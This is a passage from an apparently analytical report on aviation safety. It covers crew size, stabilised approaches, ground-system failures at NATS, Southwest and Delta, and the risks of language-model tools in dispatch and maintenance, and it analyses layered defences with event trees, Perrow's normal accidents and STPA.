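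The ratio corrects a gap in the statistics, but it does not measure how many accidents pilots prevented. Most malfunctions are minor, and many would have ended safely without any action. Nobody knows what fraction would have caused an accident, but if it were only one in 10,000, crews would still have prevented about 4,900 accidents, or 16 for each accident involving human error.

### The dispute over smaller crews

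Developers argue that automation could remove some human errors. In CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Matthew George, Merlin's chief executive, says human error causes 80 per cent of aviation accidents. The figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented, so it does not show that an aircraft with fewer pilots would crash less often.

The 2026 report describes a test flight in Rhode Island on which Merlin's system flew a Cessna Caravan from take-off to touchdown in a slight crosswind. A language-processing model interpreted instructions from a mock air traffic controller, and the system replied by radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls but said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned to a new course. Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights and that pilotless passenger flights are still far away. The company has a US Air Force contract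 worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 cargo aircraft.

Such flights show that the system can do the work, but they provide little evidence about how often rare failures occur. If "hundreds" meant 500 flights of an hour each without a dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 6 per 1,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence. When a pilot on board approves each turn, the flights also test the human and the machine together.

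The Air Line Pilots Association represents more than 79,000 pilots in the United States and Canada. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that technology can improve safety but will never replace the pilots on board, and that two trained and rested pilots will always be an airliner's most important safety feature. The union's members have jobs at stake, just as Merlin has a product to sell. A second pilot can catch mistakes and take over from an incapacitated colleague, so the union's technical case for two pilots is stronger than its claim that they will always be the most important safety feature.

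In Europe, the debate has been about two proposals. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) would leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations (SiPOs) would have one pilot for the whole flight. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), from a study commissioned by EASA, sets out the risks of both. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the research concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the unsolved problems.

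That headline overstates the finding, because the study left open whether future cockpits could make up for a missing pilot. AIN reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends any change, but EASA told AFM.aero that it does not foresee single-pilot operations within the next decade. Airbus accepted the conclusions and said that pilots would remain central. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level.

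If a lone pilot became incapacitated once in a million flight hours, the automation would have to land the aircraft safely, without human backup, in at least 999 of every 1,000 such cases to keep the rate of resulting accidents no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes trials in which a simulated incapacitation triggered an automatic emergency landing. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), in which 14 airline pilots tried a virtual co-pilot and a remote one in a simulator, reports great potential for reducing workload, which would help a lone pilot but would not solve the problem of incapacitation.

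Air France 447 does not clearly support either side of the debate over crew size. Two pilots in the cockpit did not save the aircraft, but under the extended minimum-crew proposal, only one pilot might be at the controls during a similar failure in cruise.

### Cross-checks, stabilised approaches and go-arounds

Airlines supplement pilots' alertness with procedures that specify what to compare and when to stop, so pilots spend less time diagnosing and deciding. In normal operations, one pilot flies while the other monitors the flight path and calls out deviations. On many airliners, the two pilots' displays use different sensors, so the pilots can detect a false speed by reading their speeds aloud to each other. But if both displays use the same camera-based runway position, they can show the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

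The stabilised-approach rule adds a fixed checkpoint. Beller and colleagues summarise the Flight Safety Foundation's version, which airlines adapt in their own manuals. At 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, or 500 feet in good visibility, the aircraft must meet conditions that include these:

- It is on the correct path and needs only small changes in heading and pitch.
- Its speed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it.
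- It is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, unless the crew has briefed a steeper approach.
- The flaps and landing gear are in the landing position, and the crew has finished the checklists.

If the aircraft fails any condition below that height, the crew must go around. At the descent rate used in the earlier landing example, an aircraft at 1,000 feet is about 80 seconds from touchdown. The pilots do not need to know why the aircraft is too fast, so the rule can work against a fault that nobody anticipated.

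The foundation's accident task force found that unstabilised approaches were a causal factor in 66 per cent of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. However, crews often break the rule, and the foundation has estimated that they abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. In the simulator study by Beller and colleagues, pilots went around on one of eight. According to the study, many pilots continue if a value is outside its limit only briefly and seems under control. Continuing may be reasonable on a particular approach, but a safety case that assumes a go-around every time would greatly overstate the protection this barrier provides.

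The rule also misses some errors completely. If the estimated runway position is 30 metres too far to the left, an aircraft can follow it smoothly with the right speed, descent rate and configuration, and its display can show it on course. To detect the error, the crew would have to compare the position with radio guidance, or look for the runway at the minimum height for the approach and go around if they cannot see it where it should be.

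## Failures in airline and air traffic operations on the ground

Pilots can cross-check their displays and abandon an unstable approach, but they depart with figures that other people and computers prepared. Ground staff plan the fuel, calculate the aircraft's weight, assign the crew, keep the maintenance records and schedule the departure. An error in any of this work can affect a flight even if everything on board works correctly.

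### Loss of service and loss of integrity

A loss of service means that a system stops supplying its output, while a loss of integrity means that it supplies a wrong output and nothing reveals the error.

An outage at United Airlines on 16 November 2026 left pilots unable to obtain the final weight of their aircraft. Departing flights waited until the airline fixed the problem about an hour and 40 minutes later, according to Global News' *United Airlines says system outage forced flight delays for airline*. If the system had instead supplied weights five tonnes too low, the flights could have left on time with the wrong take-off speeds.

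A system that keeps running but produces wrong outputs can be a greater safety hazard than an outage, because it gives people no reason to stop. *IT outages are plaguing air travel. Here's what to know* (Skores, 2025) quotes a former JetBlue technology chief as saying that an airline shuts down the process as soon as it has no IT system. Skores also reports that nobody keeps a central record of such outages in the United States. Wrong outputs are even harder to count, because an error that causes no trouble may never be noticed.

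Losing a service can still be dangerous if aircraft in the air depend on it. On 13 November 2026, a failure disrupted US air traffic control communications and radar feeds. The FAA stopped nearly all departures for almost five hours as a precaution, and airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights that day, according to IBTimes UK's *United Airlines Outage Halts Departing Flights Just Days After FAA Failure*. Stopping departures keeps more aircraft from entering the affected airspace, but controllers still have to guide those already there.

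### How a ground error reaches an aircraft

The table gives one possible error for each of five ground functions. The errors could come from a learned component, conventional software or a person.

| Function | Error | Effect on the flight | Check that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel planning | The forecast wind has the wrong direction | The aircraft burns more fuel than planned | Review by the dispatcher and captain, then fuel checks in flight |
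| Load calculation | The total leaves out some cargo | Take-off speed and thrust are too low | An independent calculation from the loading records |
| Crew rostering | The software counts a duty period as rest | A pilot flies while too tired | A check against legal duty limits, and the pilot's own refusal |
| Maintenance records | The record shows an inspection that nobody did | The aircraft flies with an undetected defect | Sign-off by a licensed engineer who has verified the work |
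| Traffic-flow advice | The forecast number of arrivals is too low | Controllers receive more aircraft than they can handle | Limits on how many aircraft may enter the airspace |

Suppose the load calculation gives 65 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 70. The speed needed to lift off rises with the square root of the weight, so if 140 knots is right for 65 tonnes, the aircraft needs about 145. The pilots would try to lift off about 5 knots too slow. If they had also chosen reduced thrust for the lighter weight, the aircraft would need more runway to reach a safe speed.

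A second program that repeated the calculation would get the same wrong answer if it used the same incomplete cargo list. A useful check would start from a different source, such as the loaders' own count. The captain may also notice a figure five tonnes below the usual weight for the route, but probably not one that is 500 kilograms too low.

Errors in fuel planning leave more time for correction. Suppose an aircraft flies 1,800 nautical miles at an airspeed of 450 knots and burns 2,400 kilograms of fuel an hour. With the 50-knot tailwind assumed in the plan, it needs 3.6 hours and 8,640 kilograms. If it meets a 50-knot headwind instead, it needs 4.5 hours and 10,800 kilograms, so the plan is 2,160 kilograms short. A routine fuel check after 500 miles would show 600 kilograms less fuel on board than planned. The crew could then land early to refuel if a suitable airport was within reach.

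### Machine learning and language models on the ground

EASA says organisations are already exploring AI in areas including flight operations support, air traffic control assistance, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis. It expects near-term uses to be incremental, such as finding patterns in large datasets or deciding which safety information staff should see first. Some of these tools are language models, learned components that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. EASA put language models on the programme of its September 2026 AI event as an emerging technology.

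Language models could help with several routine tasks. An airline dispatcher might ask one to summarise the notices to pilots for a route, which announce closed runways, broken lights and other temporary hazards. A mechanic might ask one to find a procedure in a maintenance manual. A maintenance organisation might use one to assign a standard code to each written defect report, so that engineers can count how often each aircraft system fails. Air traffic services can use speech recognition, usually a different kind of machine-learning model, to transcribe radio conversations.

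EASA also advises aviation authorities to find out where they and other organisations already use AI in safety-related work. This suggests that some regulators may not yet know about all of these uses. Much planning software is conventional, so a tool that an airline calls an "optimiser" may not have been trained on data.

### Invented answers, omissions and outdated sources

A language model can generate an answer without looking it up in any source. Suppose a mechanic asks how tightly to fasten a bolt, and the model has no access to the right page of the manual. It may still answer "45 newton metres", because many similar questions in its training data have answers of that form.

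Developers can reduce this risk by making the tool search the approved manual and supply the relevant passages to the model. The mechanic can then open the cited page and compare the values. But the search may find the page for another version of the aircraft, or the model may copy the wrong number from the right page.

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the answer shows that text is missing. Suppose a flight has 20 notices that matter, and a summarising tool has a one in 200 chance of omitting each one. If the omissions are independent, about 10 per cent of summaries will lack at least one notice that matters. Checking every sentence in the summary against its source would not find these omissions, so the dispatcher would have to start from the original notices.

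An answer can also accurately quote a document that is no longer valid. If the manufacturer changes the bolt's setting and the tool still searches the old manual, a mechanic who checks the cited page will find the same wrong value. The check therefore has to include the document's revision number and any temporary changes that apply to that aircraft.

### What an error rate must measure

EASA's September paper gives no error rates for any of these uses. An airline would need error rates measured on its own task, because a general score may be a poor measure of the errors that matter for that task.

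Speech recognition is usually measured by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate is hard to translate into a safety risk because it counts every error equally. For example, a controller might say "descend flight level one two zero", an instruction to descend to about 12,000 feet. A transcript that leaves out "flight" gets one of the six words wrong, an error rate of 17 per cent, but keeps the meaning. Transcribing the level as "one one zero" produces the same error rate, but the altitude is about 1,000 feet too low. A more useful test would count how often the tool gets the aircraft's call sign, altitude and heading right.

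Pilots read instructions back so that the controller can correct any misunderstanding. A speech-recognition tool could compare each readback with the instruction and warn the controller if they differ. Suppose one readback in 200 is wrong and the tool catches all of these, but its own errors also cause a false alarm for one correct readback in 50. In 10,000 readbacks, it would give 50 true alarms and 199 false ones. Controllers would still have to listen to the readbacks themselves, because they could not stop to investigate every alarm.

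A tool can also pass a small test and still make many errors in daily use. If a manual-lookup tool answers 200 independent test questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An organisation that used it 500 times a day could then get seven or eight wrong answers a day.

Wrong defect codes may do harm by hiding a pattern across many reports. Suppose engineers investigate when a fleet has 10 hydraulic leaks in a month. If the tool files one of 10 leak reports under landing gear, the count stays at nine and nobody investigates. Mechanics may have repaired every leak properly, so they have no reason to check the codes.

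### Why a fluent answer weakens review

People often judge a text by its grammar, detail and tone before they check its facts. A colleague's hurried note may contain crossed-out figures or gaps that prompt the reader to ask about them. A language model can write a wrong procedure as smoothly as a right one, so the reader doesn't see these signs of uncertainty.

EASA warns that users may trust an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias, described earlier in pilots, can also affect dispatchers and mechanics. If 99 of 100 answers are right, reviewers get little practice at finding mistakes and have a strong incentive to work quickly. A review is also less independent if the reviewer reads the model's answer first, since it can influence where the reviewer looks and what seems plausible. For important values, the reviewer could find the answer separately and then compare the two, but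 this takes more time.

### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

The three large failures described next involved conventional software. In the British one, a single flight plan stopped all automatic processing of flight plans for the country's controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a flight from Los Angeles to Paris on 28 August 2023. The airline had filed a valid plan, which led to the following sequence:

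1. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converted the plan to a standard format and added extra waypoints, the named positions along a route.
2. The British system found where the flight would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. It then tried Deauville, in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
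4. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected the system so that false data could not reach controllers.
5. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected too.

Both systems stopped within about 20 seconds. Their separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms could not protect them from a software error they shared. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of conditions.

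NATS, which provides Britain's en-route air traffic control, had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint codes. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out part of the logic when it wrote the program, and acceptance testing did not reveal the omission.

The system's response avoided a possible loss of data integrity but caused a loss of service. NATS defended this response on the grounds that the software could not determine whether one flight plan or many were affected. Frequentis added that discarding a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The review panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the problem plan. That seems right for a single bad plan, provided that staff receive an alarm and enter the flight by hand. Otherwise the flight would be missing from the controllers' data, which would be a new integrity error.

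A learned component might not have stopped. A language model extracting the exit point from the same plan could return "DVL" without raising an error. Engineers would need a separate rule, like the one in the conventional software, to reject a plan in which the flight leaves the country before entering it.

### Manual entry and traffic limits in the UK case

Automatic processing typically handled 800 flight plans an hour in busy periods, while staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. Controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or altitude. If traffic had continued as normal, the loss of service could therefore have left controllers relying on inaccurate data. Staff used most of their manual capacity to correct the data for aircraft already flying.

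NATS and Eurocontrol also limited how many aircraft could depart for UK airspace. The limit was 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. It applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so it could not hold back long-haul flights from elsewhere or aircraft already on their way.

The fault took more than four hours to fix. Each time engineers reconnected the system, a message queue sent it the same flight plan and it stopped again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took 90 minutes to reach the site. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis, only after more than four hours. Frequentis estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

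The Civil Aviation Authority received no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure, but it estimated that the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. The panel put the total cost at about £75 million to £100 million. Traffic limits and manual work had maintained safety, but at only a small fraction of normal capacity.

### Southwest's crew-scheduling collapse of December 2022

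Software can also fail its users when it runs without errors but cannot keep up. A severe winter storm began to disrupt Southwest's flights on 21 December 2022. Cancelled flights left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong cities, so schedulers had to find new crews for later flights. Southwest Airlines (2023) reports that so many flights were cancelled late that staff had to use slow manual processes, which could not keep pace.

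Suppose cancellations disrupt 400 crew assignments an hour and schedulers can repair only 300. After 10 hours, 1,000 assignments still need repair. Some of those flights then have no crew and the airline cancels them, which disrupts more assignments. Southwest stopped this cycle by cutting its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 daily departures to about 1,500 for a few days, and resumed normal operations on 30 December.

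By then, Southwest had cancelled much of its holiday schedule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers. Southwest put the cost at more than $1.1 billion before the settlement with the government, according to Fortune (2023).

Southwest Airlines says in *December Disruption* that its crew software did not stop working, and it blames the volume of changes. SWAPA, the pilots' union, told the US Senate that it had warned for years about inadequate scheduling technology. Both accounts can be true, since software can run as designed and still be inadequate for a severe disruption.

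The airline could not safely solve the problem by letting flights leave with any available crew. Rostering rules limit working hours and require suitable training. A roster that broke these rules might have kept more flights moving but put tired or unqualified crews on them.

A learned scheduling tool could have a similar weakness, although this failure did not involve machine learning. If the tool's training data came mostly from ordinary days and small storms, a disruption across the whole network would be out of distribution. The tool would also need to work quickly, because even an excellent roster is useless after the flight's scheduled departure.

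### Delta's recovery from the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). Delta Air Lines' *July 2024 operation* (2024) explains that more than half of its IT systems used Windows, and that staff had to repair and restart each affected system by hand. The applications then needed more time to synchronise their data.

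The crew system took longest to recover. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that a crew-tracking tool could not process the unprecedented number of changes. The tool was running again by about 11 a.m. on the first day, according to *2024 Delta Air Lines disruption*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Delta did not report a return to normal until 25 July. If the tool was running by about 11 a.m., the backlog caused much more of the delay than the tool's initial shutdown.

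Delta Air Lines (2024) reported 7,000 cancellations over five days. The airline lost about $380 million in revenue and had an extra $170 million in non-fuel expenses, while the cancellations saved it $50 million in fuel. The net cost was about $500 million.

Delta and its suppliers disagree about who caused the long recovery. In its lawsuit, Delta accuses CrowdStrike of releasing the update without proper testing or a staged rollout, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help. Associated Press' *Microsoft letter says Delta lied when it blamed the software company* (2024) reports Microsoft's claim that Delta's key crew system probably did not run on Windows.

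Every party to the dispute has money or a reputation to protect. The software update started the disruption, but it does not explain why Delta cancelled so many more flights than other US airlines. Delta's difficulty with the crew backlog resembles Southwest's, even though Southwest's disruption began with a storm.

The case involved conventional software, but a supplier could cause a similar problem by updating a language model that many airlines use. A faulty update might stop the service for all of them at once, or leave it running but giving more wrong answers, which would be harder to notice. Releasing the update to a few users first would limit both kinds of damage, if someone checks the answers before the rollout continues.

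### Shared responsibility, sign-off and safety management

At US airlines, the captain and the dispatcher share responsibility for a flight's plan, and either can refuse to let the flight depart, so each can stop an error the other misses. This second check is less useful if both read the same computer-generated summary. If the summary leaves out a closed runway, a captain who receives only the summary cannot notice the omission.

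In maintenance, a licensed engineer has to certify the work before the aircraft returns to service. The signature protects against errors if the engineer inspects the part or has direct evidence of what others did. Signing because a language model has written a complete and convincing record would add no protection. The sign-off system can also fail together with other services. *American Airlines Halted Nationwide By IT Outage*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that a 2026 outage prevented the airline from both obtaining flight plans and submitting electronic maintenance sign-offs.

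Manual methods can keep some flights moving when an automated system fails. On 22 November 2026, Delta's automatic weight-and-balance system failed, and staff used manual methods to dispatch flights safely. More than 1,600 flights were late, according to AVweb's *Delta Weight-and-Balance Outage Delays More Than 1,600 Flights*, though weather caused some of the delays. Staff need regular practice with manual methods, and managers have to reduce traffic to the number of flights that staff can handle without rushing.

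The safety management system behind these checks is an organisation's regular process for finding hazards, assessing risks, approving changes and learning from incidents. Frequentis considered NATS's safety process one of the most robust among its customers, but it still did not catch the flight-planning error. The Civil Aviation Authority had chosen not to audit upgrades to the system, partly because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. No safety incidents occurred on the day, which supports that judgement, but the authority had not given enough weight to the effect on passengers.

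Changes to learned components could add to the regulator's work. NATS notified the regulator of 101 changes in 2023, and the regulator audited 38. If every retrained model or new document collection required a notification, the regulator would have to choose more carefully which changes to examine. A safety process should also consider wrong outputs separately from outages, because a tool's uptime does not measure how often its answers are right.

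### Whether people can check every output

Tool qualification is the formal process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its output to be used in safety-related work. Under EASA's principle, a tool may not need qualification if it is fully and independently verified. This is reasonable because the check would catch an error before it mattered, but it depends on how much work the check requires.

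| Task | A full and independent check | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Load calculation | A separate program repeats the calculation from the loaders' records | Yes, if those records are accurate |
| Manual lookup | The mechanic opens the current approved page and reads the whole procedure | Usually, because reading a page takes less time than finding it |
| Defect coding | Another person codes every report without seeing the tool's answer | Only for small numbers of reports |
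| Summary of notices | The dispatcher reads every original notice | Yes, but the summary then saves little time |
| Live speech transcription | Someone listens to every transmission and corrects the text | Rarely, because the next transmission may follow within seconds |

Suppose a tool codes 1,000 defect reports a day and a full check takes three minutes per report. Checking them all would take 50 hours of work a day. Staff could check a random sample of 50 in two and a half hours and use it to estimate the tool's error rate, but they would miss most of the errors. If 1 per cent of the codes are wrong, the sample will contain no errors on about 60 per cent of days.

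The British flight-planning failure illustrates the staffing problem. NATS estimated that manual entry at 80 per cent of the automatic system's capacity would require about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected the volume of manual entries to raise the error rate to an unacceptable level. Checking an existing flight plan may take less time than entering one, but the figures show that checking every item can quickly become impractical.

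An organisation could claim that its staff fully verify a tool's output when they only glance at it. Before relying on EASA's principle, it should add known errors to a trial and count how many the reviewers find under normal time pressure. If they find 90 of 100, the other 10 would reach the next barrier, and the tool should have to be qualified.

Some tasks could be redesigned to make the model's output easier to check. For example, a language model could sort notices by importance without removing or rewriting any of them, and a conventional program could then confirm that every original notice was still in the list. The dispatcher would still have to read the notices near the bottom, because the model could have ranked a runway closure too low.

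## Whether several layers together contain a failure

The dispatcher who reads every notice, the captain who reviews the flight plan and the crew who look for the runway are layers in the same defence. Each misses some errors, so the safety of a flight depends on how the layers work together.

A landing system can have many layers. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a design that checks a runway detector's output using the detector's own confidence score, the geometry of the runway, radio guidance, and a position from satellite and inertial sensors. A health monitor and two higher-level management systems add further checks. The argument that such layers contain a failure has four premises:

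1. Each layer catches a useful share of the errors that reach it.
2. The layers do not all miss an error for the same reason.
3. A new layer does not create a hazard comparable to the one it reduces.
4. People notice when a layer has weakened, and they repair it.

If all four premises are true, each layer removes much of the remaining risk, as in Reason's model. If any of them is false, adding a layer may give little protection or even make an accident more likely.

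### An event tree for the runway detector

An event tree starts with one event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements from a real landing system.

Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000. On a clear day, the monitor misses 5 per cent of these errors, and the crew misses 10 per cent of those that remain. A final warning, based on a separate navigation source, fails in 1 per cent of the remaining cases. In fog, the crew cannot see the runway and misses 80 per cent of the errors that reach them. The warning also fails more often in fog, in 10 per cent of the remaining cases, because pilots who cannot see outside take longer to believe it.

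| Out of one billion approaches | Clear day | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| The detector makes a dangerous error | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The monitor also misses it | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The crew also misses it | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| The last warning also fails | 50 | 4,000 |
| Uncaught errors per approach | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The result in fog is 80 times worse, even on the optimistic assumption that the detector and its monitor work as well as on a clear day. If fog also caused a dangerous error on one approach in 100, and the monitor missed half of these errors, the rate would rise to 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one approach in 2,500.

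These rates are per approach, while the FAA's ceilings are per flight hour. If every flight lasts two hours and includes one approach, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is 25 times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition. An uncaught error would not always be catastrophic, because an aircraft that lands beside the runway may stop safely on grass. This makes the ground beside the runway another layer of defence. IATA found that in several accidents in 2025, rigid obstacles near runways had probably made a survivable event fatal.

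### How much each layer catches

A layer can be useful even if it misses many errors. Three layers that each stop half of the errors reaching them would together stop seven in eight.

Some evidence also comes from an aircraft flown by a learned component. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe preparations for flight tests in which policies trained by reinforcement learning would control the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed military aircraft. The first of these flights took place in July 2023. The aircraft's computer limited the size of each command and disabled the policy if the aircraft went beyond set speeds or altitudes. Developers had also trained the policies to stay within limits, and a remote pilot could disable them at any time. Bowers and Thomas judged this arrangement "effective but imperfect".

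One weakness was that the command limiter checked the size of each command but did not check for dangerous combinations or sequences. For example, if it allowed roll rates of up to 30 degrees per second in either direction, commands to roll left at 10, right at 20 and then left at 30 degrees per second would all pass, even if the aircraft rocked more violently each time.

A layer's success rate therefore depends on the kind of error. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested did only slightly better than rejecting images at random. To support the event tree, engineers would have to test the monitor on the detector's natural errors, and then test crews on the errors the monitor misses, which may also be the hardest for people to notice.

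### Causes that several layers share

Designers can reduce shared causes of failure by choosing layers that depend on different things. For example, a warning based on radio guidance could still help in fog if the crew acted on it without waiting to see the runway.

Average success rates can make it hard to see a cause that affects several layers. If 2 per cent of approaches take place in fog, the event tree gives an overall rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, and more than 60 per cent of the risk comes from the approaches in fog. An engineer who multiplied the layers' average miss rates together would get only about 6.7 × 10⁻⁸, roughly half the true figure, because this method ignores that the crew and the warning both do worse in fog. As with parallel channels, adding layers does little to reduce the risk from a cause that affects them all.

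A failure can also disable the layer that should contain it. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes two aircraft batteries that malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. In one case, fans and valves should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move.

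The handbook adds that conventional methods assume each part behaves the same in combination as it does alone. Crews may behave differently, because a monitor that has been silent for months can make them less alert. If this raised the crew's miss rate on a clear day from 10 to 20 per cent, the final rate would double to 10⁻⁷ per approach. The monitor would still be well worth having, because without it the final rate would be 10⁻⁶ even with a fully alert crew, but it would reduce that rate tenfold instead of twentyfold.

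### Hazards that a new layer adds

The monitor reduces uncaught errors on a clear day from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach, but its false alarms cause unnecessary go-arounds. If it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of approaches, these go-arounds would cancel the benefit only if about one in 10,000 of them ended in an accident. If the figure were one in a million, the benefit would be almost a hundred times the harm. Engineers can limit the harm by restricting what a layer may do, as the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system did when they gave priority to not interfering with the pilot.

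A protective layer can cause an accident without any part failing. Thomas (2018) describes the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. Reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so conventional software blocked it until the aircraft had landed. The software detected a landing from conditions that included a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels slid over water on the runway, so the software delayed the wheel brakes by four seconds and reverse thrust by nine. The pilots could not override it. The aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway when reverse thrust began, and it ran off the end and caught fire.

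A runtime monitor could make the same kind of mistake. If it rejected a correct runway position when the aircraft was just above the ground and prevented the pilots from using it, the monitor would cause the loss of guidance. Testing the monitor only on wrong positions would not reveal this hazard.

### Weakened layers that nobody notices

Aircraft manufacturers and regulators often fix a weakness quickly once they know about it. After the Warsaw crash, Airbus lowered the load threshold from 6.3 to 2 tonnes. In 2025, regulators ordered the removal of the A320's L104 software less than a month after the JetBlue incident.

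However, a good layer can hide the decline of an earlier one. Suppose the runway monitor stops working without any warning. On clear days, the rate of uncaught errors rises twentyfold, to one in a million approaches, but an airline that flies 100,000 approaches a year would probably see no accident for several years. Its crews would catch about 90 detector errors a year instead of four or five. The airline could find the broken monitor from this increase, but only if crews reported the errors they caught.

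Some layers are also hard to test. On the XQ-58A, the test team could not easily change the speed and altitude limits at which the computer would disable the policy, so it could not test this protection without flying the aircraft to its real limits. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design.

Learning from accidents is also incomplete. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share ranged from 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19 per cent in Africa. If investigators do not publish what failed, other airlines may keep the same weakness.

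### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable however hard people try to prevent them. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* applies this to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that designers and operators do not expect. It is tightly coupled if a failure spreads quickly and there is little time or spare capacity to stop it. In a system with both properties, several small failures can combine to defeat the safeguards before anyone understands what is happening.

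Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which much of a reactor core melted. Four failures combined, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them separately. One of the four was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow calls this a system accident, and distinguishes it from the much more common accidents caused by an ordinary, preventable failure.

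Aircraft are among Perrow's examples of complex, tightly coupled systems. A landing in fog with the runway detector is complex because one camera may supply the detector, its monitor and the pilots' display, so a single bad image can affect all three in different ways. It is also tightly coupled, because from 200 feet the crew has about 16 seconds before touchdown to sort out the conflict.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept that these two properties increase risk, but consider Perrow too pessimistic. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for extra safety broke off, blocked the flow of coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But they argue that Perrow overlooked other engineering remedies, such as removing a hazard, simplifying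 the design or loosening the coupling. Air traffic control loosens the coupling by keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

An airline could loosen the coupling around the runway detector by allowing its use only if the pilots can see the runway from 1,000 feet. They would then have about 80 seconds to notice and correct an error, instead of 16. But the airline would give up camera guidance in fog, where it might be most useful. Perrow's theory helps explain why an airline might be reluctant to make this trade, though it does not show that the trade is impossible.

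Another group of researchers argued that training, shared safety goals and redundancy can let organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents. Their examples included air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are loosely coupled by design, so their safety supports Perrow's account of what causes accidents. This evidence has little bearing on an automatic landing that has to succeed within seconds.

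### Leveson on accidents without a failed barrier

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who also worked on the experiment with 27 programs, argues that failed parts and barriers cannot explain every accident, because parts can all meet their requirements and still interact unsafely. She treats safety as a problem of control. People and software must keep the system within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident can happen when those constraints are missing or not enforced.

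The loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft illustrates the difference. According to the *STPA Handbook*, sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The software requirements did not mention these signals, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The missing constraint was to ignore the signals until the legs had finished unfolding.

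Leveson's approach includes barriers as one form of control, along with design, procedures, regulation and incentives, so it is compatible with layered defence. Analysts using it examine what each layer commands, what information the layer uses, and whether its action could be dangerous in some circumstances.

### STPA applied to a go-around command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method Leveson developed for finding such problems before an accident. It has four steps:

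1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why the unsafe command might occur, and write constraints to prevent it.

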